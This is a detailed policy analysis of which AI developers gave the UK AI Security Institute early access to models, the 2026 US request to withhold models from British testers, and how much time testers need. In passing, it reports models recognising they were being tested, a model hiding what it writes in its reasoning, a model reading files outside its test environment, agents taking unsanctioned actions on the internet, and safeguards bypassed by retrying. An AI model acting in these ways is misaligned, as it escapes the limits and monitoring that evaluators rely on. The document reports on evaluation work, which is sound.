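A month after the letter, Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups were worried about Google DeepMind's "novel way to release new models".

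### Five weeks of "pre-deployment" testing

The choice of release date also affects how long outside testers appear to have had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of developers by an American nonprofit, reports that Google DeepMind gave an outside tester more than three and up to five weeks of continuous access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before deployment. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is between two and three weeks, so Google appears to have allowed more time.

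But Google's outside testers worked on Preview 05-06, which Google released on 6 May. Even if one of them had it for five full weeks before then, the work would have begun on 1 April, a week after the public got Gemini 2.5 Pro. The testing was "pre-deployment" only in the sense that it came before the production version, which Google released in June. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, confirms that the outside groups did not test the final version.

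Google's testers also had shallower access than the best that OpenAI gave. They could question the model with its safety filters off, but the Future of Life Institute lists no deeper access. At least one of OpenAI's testers had a version without trained refusals. Google limited how many questions testers could send, though it allowed them more than customers.

These figures can't be assumed to apply to AISI. Google did not name the groups, and it tends to mention AISI separately from Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, so AISI may have had different terms. The *Gemini 2.5* report explains that Google gives the outside groups only its most capable models, those with the largest jumps in ability. When the report was written, the groups had received 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro but none of the smaller, faster Flash models.

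### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which works on several possible answers at once, on 1 August 2025, this time with the model card ready the same day. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports only interim findings from outside groups on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes outside tests for deceptive behaviour as "still ongoing".

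The unfinished tests mattered more than usual because, in August, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for helping a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties. Google released the model with extra protections and later concluded that it had not reached the threshold.

The interim findings show that some outsiders had the model before release. The card does not name them, so AISI's access is unconfirmed.

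### Gemini 3

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In Pichai's announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's technology chief, wrote that the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". This is the clearest statement Google has made about AISI's access to any particular Gemini model, but it gives no date or number of days.

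AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's announcement referred readers to a model card. Google could have used the model's "preview" label as an excuse, as it had with the "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apart from the timelines, this release was close to what the lawmakers had asked for, whether or not their letter influenced Google.

Google says in its safety report for the model that outside groups tested "a similar earlier version" and that the final version was not materially more capable. Google does not attribute any result in the report to AISI.

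Google held back Gemini 3 Deep Think, the more powerful reasoning mode, for some weeks so that safety testers, whom it did not name, could try it first. AISI's access is unconfirmed for both Deep Think and the later Gemini 3 models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini, but did not specify which version of Gemini AISI had tested or when.

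### Gemini 4

Gemini 4 was the first new generation since Google DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access" in December 2025. Its first model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a limited release. Digital Journal reported on 30 September 2026 that Google was withholding it from the public for the time being (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*).

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October. The full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), also dates from October, so it came out after the limited release. Its table of contents lists independent outside testing for cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the headings don't name the testers. The general section on outside testing, which begins on page 19, is the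 first place to look for AISI.

AISI's study of 2 December 2026 and an ifeng article make it fairly likely that AISI had access to Argon before its release. According to ifeng, Argon wrote in its reasoning during a test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The article reports this alongside a result from AISI's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Taylor and colleagues describe their findings as coming from pre-deployment testing.

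Early access to Argon is unconfirmed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also covers "what others are reporting", and Google had published its own findings on how easy Argon is to monitor, so the paper's remark about Argon could come from Google's tests. Even if AISI ran the test itself, it could have done so in the nine weeks between the limited release and its study.

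The same is true of Gemini 4 Carbon, reported on 28 October in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

### The dates together

"Not stated" and "unconfirmed" have the same meanings as in the table for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Release | AISI's first access | Time AISI had before release | Snapshot tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
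| Gemini Ultra | 8 February 2024 | by 7 February 2024 | at least 1 day | not stated | The Verge Today, from the Financial Times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 (limited) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 ("experimental") | after release, no date given | none | none before release | TIME |
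| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | not stated | not stated | not stated | Pichai |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | December 2025 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (limited) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | ifeng, which leaves the timing open |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |

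## Meta, xAI, the Chinese labs and others outside the arrangement

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each confirmed giving AISI at least one model before release. Early access is unconfirmed for Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the leading Chinese developers. This does not mean they all refused, since some never promised access and AISI may have tested some of their models without saying so.

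The blog where AISI announces its work does not mention Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Amazon or Mistral in any title or summary from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. This is only weak evidence that AISI had no access to their models.

### Meta

Meta was on the Bletchley list and later signed the Seoul commitments. In April 2024, Politico reported that Meta had not shared its next model with AISI. Meta's Nick Clegg said this was because AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

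Clegg's argument is reasonable in general. If dozens of governments each wanted their own test, releases would slow down and more people would have access to unreleased models. His position also fits the Bletchley statement, which ties each government's role to models developed in its own country.

The argument is weaker against AISI in particular. On 2 April 2024, AISI had announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and "share model access", so a company could have dealt with both governments through a single test. Anthropic did so later that year with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI did so with o1.

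Meta's relationship with the American institute also seems to have been looser than Clegg implied. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Meta was not included. In June 2026 the US government was still asking Meta to share its models for review, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs. So more than two years after Clegg's remark, Meta apparently had no formal agreement to give either government early access. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has signed one since.

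Meta's main models used to be the Llama family. Meta published their weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves, so AISI could test any of them after release. Access before release has not been confirmed for any of them.

In 2026 Meta moved to a new model family called Muse, and its documentation became much more detailed. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, published on 8 April, promised reports on the company's tests and release decisions. The first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April and is more than 150 pages long. It names Apollo Research as an independent tester. An outside team also found a few ways around the model's safeguards, most of which Meta fixed before launch, so some outsiders had the model early. The contents page lists a section on third-party attacks on the safeguards but none on testing by governments,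 and the summary of risks does not mention AISI.

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would materially help someone trying to use chemical or biological weapons, and rated it "high risk" in that area. It released the model after deciding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". AISI has tested such capabilities and safeguards since 2024, and a test by AISI would have been a useful check on Meta's decision.

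Apollo's results suggest another reason. Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before. In a follow-up, Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities, and thought that publicly available test materials might have contributed. AISI keeps some of its chemistry and biology questions private, so Muse Spark might have found those tests harder to recognise.

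Meta allows some outside testing. The private security lab Irregular announced in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it had started working with Meta, though it is unclear whether it tested the model before or after release. In July Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes as available to outside developers as well as in Meta's own products.

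Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Meta claimed that the model matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, but published no benchmarks with the claim (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If Meta is right, Muse Wonder is the kind of model that the Bletchley agreement was about. It is unconfirmed whether AISI had early access to any Muse model.

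### Why open weights change the problem

When Muse Wonder came out, Meta had not announced whether it would publish the model's weights. Constantin noted that Meta had so far opened a small Muse model, with 30 billion parameters, and kept its flagship closed. Three days later, Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Meta had released an open model 27 times that size. Meta now seems willing to open large models too.

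Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs the developer's permission to test it. Testers can run the model on their own computers or rent it from a hosting company for as long as they like, and they can train it further to remove its refusals. With a closed model, AISI has to ask the developer to switch off the external safeguards, and it loses access when the developer ends it.

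AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is an example of such testing. For the paper, AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using the developers' own services. When the DeepSeek model refused some tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Meta's staff also used open models when they compared Muse Spark's skill at social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attack) with that of three Chinese models, because closed rivals had refused too many requests to be useful for comparison.

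So AISI needs less help from developers to test open-weight models, but testing them before release matters more. If AISI finds a dangerous weakness in a closed model after release, the developer can tighten the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't recall copies already downloaded. AISI writes that after publication the options for controlling a model "are lost permanently".

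Some of the safeguards behind Muse Spark's lower risk rating detect persistent misuse and monitor users over time, which Meta can do only on a service it runs. If Meta published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could run it without that monitoring. Refusals trained into the model would remain, but these are often easy to remove.

A test has to happen quite early to allow every remedy. A developer that gets a bad result the day before publishing a model's weights can still delay or keep them private, but filtering dangerous material out of the training data would mean repeating much of the training. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning.

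Early access to open-weight models is arguably less urgent than it might seem, because they trail closed models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it was about seven months behind. AISI has therefore often seen comparable abilities in a closed model first. Open weights also have benefits, including for AISI's own research into how models work.

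But the lag was longer through most of 2025, at six to ten months, so defenders now have less time to prepare. AISI's figures cover only cyber capabilities, so they don't measure how far open-weight models trail in biology. Closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that matched those two would be far more useful to an attacker than GLM-5.2.

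### The Chinese developers

No Chinese company was on the Bletchley list. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not among the sixteen original signatories, so they broke no promise made at either summit if they gave AISI no access to their models. Signing did not oblige Zhipu to give AISI access either.

AISI's published tests of Chinese models all seem to have come after release. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were already public when AISI reported its results. In the same post, AISI said it would test Moonshot's Kimi K3 "on this same basis" once the weights were out, which implies it had also waited for the other two models' weights. AISI did not publicly name the open-weight models it had tested internally in 2025.

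AISI moved faster than planned on Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model to customers on 16 July 2026 and intended to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, seven days after the release and four days before the deadline for the weights, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment, which CAISI (2026) describes as preliminary. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot released the weights afterwards.

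This doesn't count as pre-deployment access, because the public could already use the model. But it does have the main advantage of an early test, since the results were available while Moonshot could still have kept the weights private. Any developer that launches an open-weight model as an online service before publishing the weights gives outside testers a similar opportunity, even without an agreement.

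On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In 41 other tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 of them. It is unclear whether Moonshot considered any of these results before it published the weights.

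CAISI writes that the two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They therefore probably used a hosted service and did not have an early copy of the weights. Nothing in the assessment indicates that Moonshot gave them special access.

The American institute, CAISI, has also tested Chinese models on its own. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and later Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released in November 2025. It is unconfirmed whether AISI has tested any models from Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, before or after release.

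### xAI and the American agreements of May 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, was on the Bletchley list and signed the Seoul commitments. AISI's early access is unconfirmed for every Grok model, and xAI has given no known reason for staying outside.

xAI has made a clearer promise to the US government. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations". CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

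The American arrangements seem to allow deep access. NIST says developers frequently provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings by staff from across the government. It does not mention AISI or sharing models with other countries. The announcement describes only what the parties agreed to do, so it doesn't show that CAISI had any particular Grok model before release.

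xAI probably did not make the same promise to Britain. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI all agreed to give both CAISI and AISI models to test before deployment. But Microsoft, which had announced agreements with both institutes on the same day, spoke only for itself, and AISI announced a new partnership only with Microsoft. ITPro seems to have confused the companies working with each institute.

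Google DeepMind had already promised AISI priority access in December 2025, so it now had access agreements with both governments. Microsoft agreed to early testing with the Americans and to a vaguer partnership with the British. For xAI, only the American agreement is documented. In October 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) still listed xAI only among the companies that had agreed to American reviews.

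A company can therefore give early access to one government and not the other. The Bletchley and Seoul texts give xAI some justification for dealing only with Washington, but neither prevents it from also sharing Grok with AISI.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Inflection AI

Microsoft has the most substantial relationship with AISI of these four. Microsoft writes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that its agreements with AISI and the US center include "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models". The paragraph on Britain is narrower and covers research into methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* also describes research, including work on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, but doesn't mention a particular model or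 access before release.

Four weeks after signing, Microsoft launched seven models it had developed itself (Suleyman, 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine*). The launch was an obvious opportunity to use the partnership, but it is unconfirmed whether AISI had access to any of the models beforehand.

Amazon Web Services supports the Alignment Project, AISI's programme for funding research on keeping AI systems under control. Computer Weekly also lists Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the project's supporters. Amazon's support does not give AISI access to the company's models.

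It is unconfirmed whether AISI had early access to models from Mistral or Inflection AI. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in March 2024, and Inflection soon stopped competing to build frontier models.

### Developer by developer

Meta is the only developer in the table with a known public reason for not sharing its models, and that reason dates from April 2024.

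| Developer | On the Bletchley list | Original Seoul signatory | AISI access before release | Other documented work with AISI or tests by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | yes | yes | reportedly none by 19 April 2024; unconfirmed since | none known |
| xAI | yes | yes | unconfirmed | none known |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | unconfirmed | research partnership, May 2026; supports the Alignment Project |
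| Amazon | yes (Amazon Web Services) | yes | unconfirmed | supports the Alignment Project |
| Mistral AI | yes | yes | unconfirmed | none known |
| Inflection AI | yes | yes | unconfirmed | none known |
| Zhipu | no | yes | unconfirmed | GLM-5.2, tested after release |
| DeepSeek | no | no | unconfirmed | V4-Pro, tested after release |
| Moonshot AI | no | no | unconfirmed | Kimi K3, tested after release but before the weights were public |
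| Alibaba | no | no | unconfirmed | none known |

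## The US request to withhold models from British testers in 2026

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and had not publicly said why. The White House dropped the request in October.

### June: export controls and managed launches

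The US government had already cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models once that year. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not check its many users' nationalities, so the order in effect shut down both models worldwide. ChinaTalk reported that the order came in a private letter, apparently prompted by a way to bypass the model's safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

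The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Mythos 5 became available again only to "a set of US organizations" that the government had approved, according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page.

AISI was testing Mythos 5 on 25 July, although an order against all foreign nationals would seem to include its staff. Either the order had never applied to AISI or the Americans had restored its access. eWeek noted that AISI could test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could otherwise use it. A US-only customer list therefore doesn't by itself explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1.

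In June, the US also introduced a new system for reviewing models before launch. President Trump's executive order allowed government reviews of up to 30 days and expressly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also responsible for the later request about AISI.

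All of this was officially voluntary, but *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only.

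### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

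A Cabinet Office spokesperson told Kelly that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and said it had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the report about Mythos 5.1. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that AISI lacked access to the model. De Zoete was in a position to know, so the lack of access is well established.

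Mythos 5.1 was the kind of model AISI exists to test. Anthropic says in the system card that the model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any it had released, and could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model was also unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor. AISI had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra for this problem.

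METR examined Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and another outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic names no government tester in the card's general section on outside testing.

The press reports name only Mythos 5.1, and it is unconfirmed whether AISI had early access to Fable 5.1. Once Fable 5.1 was public, AISI could presumably have tested it like any customer, but the model's safeguards block much of the relevant work.

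### Politico's report

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The next day, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

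The evidence for this request is much better than what the press had for the refusals of 2024. The sources came from both governments, and the American official defended the request instead of denying it. The official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

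All three sources were anonymous. Both companies declined to comment, and neither Politico nor Bloomberg got a reply from the White House. Nobody appears to have published the request or its date.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

The White House's request is probably why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but this is an inference. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

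The best evidence about the request is Anthropic's launch announcement for Mythos 5.1. According to Stan, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. So the government had some say over who got the model, but the announcement doesn't mention AISI or a request to withhold the model from it.

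Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models with British officials, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so any testing before release would have happened in August, and a request made later in September can't have caused the decision. Either the White House asked earlier than Butcher suggests, or Anthropic was following an existing policy, as the American official's remark implies. Politico described a request, not the order that Butcher reports.

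AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. If both companies were under the same request by then, the Americans may have finished with Astra first. OpenAI may also have shared Astra before the request arrived, or it may not have complied.

Anthropic might also have been reluctant to give AISI a model even more capable than those involved in an incident a few weeks earlier. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. AISI called this "a serious security incident", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, eWeek reported.

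The incident may have contributed to the decision but doesn't explain it very well. Anthropic could have let AISI test Mythos 5.1 for misalignment without internet access. OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6 Astra even though its own model was involved in the same incident. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but also did not get Mythos 5.1. That fits an American restriction on foreign access better than a dispute with AISI.

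### Neither the first refusal nor clearly the second

Before Mythos 5.1, AISI had also lacked pre-release access to Opus 4.1 and, very probably, Claude 3, although Kelly called Mythos 5.1 the first Anthropic model it had missed.

The Financial Times claimed more narrowly that no "major model" had been kept from AISI before launch. The word "major" rules out Opus 4.1, a minor upgrade, as a counterexample, but not Claude 3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A foreign government had probably asked for AISI to be left out of testing Mythos 5.1, and that does seem to be new.

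The evidence for a second refusal is weaker. Kelly (2026) wrote in the subheading of a later article, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The article mentions the models released on 22 September, which were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so the second model would be Opus 5.5.

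Kelly's only cited source for the claim that Anthropic withheld Opus 5.5 is Politico's report, which described a request covering new models in general. Neither Anthropic nor AISI appears to have confirmed the claim, and Kelly's own headline says only that the companies "could" withhold models. Stan's article from the same day names only Mythos 5.1. The evidence therefore supports one withheld model, Mythos 5.1, while the withholding of Opus 5.5 is unconfirmed.

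### October: access resumes

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

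The British government confirmed the change the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology bosses together, according to Stan.

Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

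The first report of the request came 17 days before the first report of its reversal, but the request itself may have lasted much longer. Google may also have been affected. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again. Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon came on 30 September, between the two reports. If the request covered Google, it could have denied AISI early access to Argon.

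Neither government appears to have published the terms of the new understanding. The day after Narayan's announcement, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

It is also unclear whether AISI now gets a model at the same time as the American testers or has to wait for them to finish. If the Americans take the full 30 days and the developer releases the model as soon as they are done, a promise of access "after US review" gives AISI no time to test it before release.

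Some evidence from November suggests that the understanding works. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to "vetted organizations" and, unlike at the launch of Mythos 5.1, does not say that they must be American. But Anthropic and AISI have not said whether the Americans had it first. It is also unconfirmed whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

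### Protectionism or sequencing

Some observers saw the request as the start of a more protectionist US policy. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the Financial Times report "just the start of what is to come", according to The Next Web. McBride argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see a British-led network of safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

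The June export controls support McBride's prediction, since they showed that Washington was prepared to cut off every foreign user of a model at once. The October reversal counts against it, at least for now.

The American official said the US simply wanted to go first. The first users of a model that is very good at finding software flaws can fix their own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. The White House had taken the same approach with GPT-5.6 in June, when it limited American companies' access as well. The request, as reported, was to withhold models from Britain only until the US had tested them.

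A US wish to test first is the better explanation for the request, but doesn't fully justify it. AISI is a close ally's government testing body, and it is hard to see how letting it test a model in August would have endangered American systems more than giving the model to private partners on 1 September. If the US finishes testing after the release date, going first also keeps AISI from testing before release.

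Less evidence supports other explanations. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it regulated online speech less heavily, but the official who defended the request to Politico gave a different reason.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain's standing. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. An American review may also tell the public less, as Gizmodo reported in June that CAISI would probably keep testing models but that it was unclear whether it could publish the results. If AISI doesn't test a model, there may be no published government assessment of it.

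The Next Web suggested in September that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI before release. It is unconfirmed whether Opus 5.5 reached AISI before release, but Mythos 5.2 did. So far the episode looks more like an exception than a lasting policy, but the White House ended it and could make the request again.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Some critics think the motive hardly matters. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Mythos 5.1 illustrates his argument, because a company with a long record of cooperation stopped sharing its most capable model and AISI could not compel it to continue.

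The government has defended the voluntary system mainly by saying that it works. Narayan gave evidence to Parliament on 8 July, eight weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan noted that AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

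Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and in August the minister still would not rule it out. But the government had announced no plan for compulsory testing. According to Butcher, the legal changes it was preparing in October would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches, but would not give AISI any access.

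The voluntary system may give AISI more than a law would, which is a better argument for it than its record. AISI has often received things that customers don't get, such as a model's full reasoning or a version without external classifiers. A law would have to list all of this in advance, and a company that resented the law could supply only the minimum. eWeek notes that a legal duty would also need to define whether AISI tests only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The unsanctioned actions in July came from agents with that kind of access.

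A British law requiring companies to share their models would bind the companies but not the White House. If Washington requested that a company withhold a model, the company could reply that British law required it to share. The law would not help much against an export order like the one in June, because an American company would almost certainly obey its own government, even if that meant keeping the model out of Britain. A British law might even encourage Washington to issue orders instead of requests.

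### Models that nobody in Britain can buy

Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it is unclear whether a British law could have applied to it. Parliament can legislate about what companies do abroad, but enforcing such a law is harder and in practice depends on whether the company has something to lose in Britain, such as customers, staff or government contracts.

What the duty covers would depend largely on what triggers it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a law about models, unlike one about products, could have covered Mythos 5.1 through Fable 5.1, its public version. The table assumes that Fable 5.1 was on sale in Britain from 1 September, like the rest of the general release.

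| What triggers the duty to share | Would it have covered Mythos 5.1? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a particular product in Britain | No, only Fable 5.1 | AISI might get only the version with safeguards |
| Offering any version of a model in Britain | Yes, through Fable 5.1 | A developer could release every version abroad first |
| Doing business in Britain at all | Yes | A US order could forbid the company to comply |

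The second option looks the most practical because it regulates access to the British market, which Britain controls, and would still have given AISI a claim to the underlying model. But it guarantees a test only before the British release. A developer could launch in the US, wait a month and then give AISI the model before selling it in Britain. AISI's findings would come too late to affect the US launch, and British customers would get new models later than everyone else.

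A duty on any company that does business in Britain would close that gap, but it would put Britain in direct conflict with Washington whenever the US wanted a model withheld from British testers. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to choose between the British market and their relationship with their own government, and they are unlikely to choose Britain.

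## Judging whether testers had enough time

Early access is useful only if testers can finish their tests in time for the developer to act on the results. The number of days testers get is a rough measure of this, but it doesn't account for what they were allowed to do, which version of the model they had, or whether their own systems were ready.

### What testers do with the days

In its early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute says it designs and reviews its experiments and approves a draft of the report before it receives a model, so that it can start testing as soon as it has access. It restricts information about each test to named staff and gives each pre-deployment exercise a code name.

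Testers then connect the model to their systems and run automated tests. Some are sets of questions, and another AI model marks the answers using experts' marking schemes. Others are longer tasks in which the model being tested works as an agent with tools.

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers haven't found the right way to bring it out. They therefore try different prompts, settings and tools, look for ways around the safeguards, and fine-tune the model if the developer lets them. This is called elicitation. AISI can plan the procedure beforehand but not the final prompts, which depend on the model. It keeps elicitation tasks separate from scored tasks, because practising on the scored tasks would make the model look more capable than it is.

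Tests can also be faulty. In the exercise that led to AISI's security incident in July 2026, some instructions were faulty, and the model wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the limits set for it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists this as one of the causes, though the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed. A tester with no time to read the transcripts might have missed the faulty instructions and blamed only the model.

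Testers finish by comparing the model's results with those of people and other models, checking the results, and reporting to the developer while it can still make changes.

### Three days, one week and four weeks

AISI has published rough durations for three tiers of testing. It moves to a higher tier only if the tier below produces worrying or surprising results.

- Light tests are automated. AISI can run them in a few days, or in one to two weeks including checks and a report.
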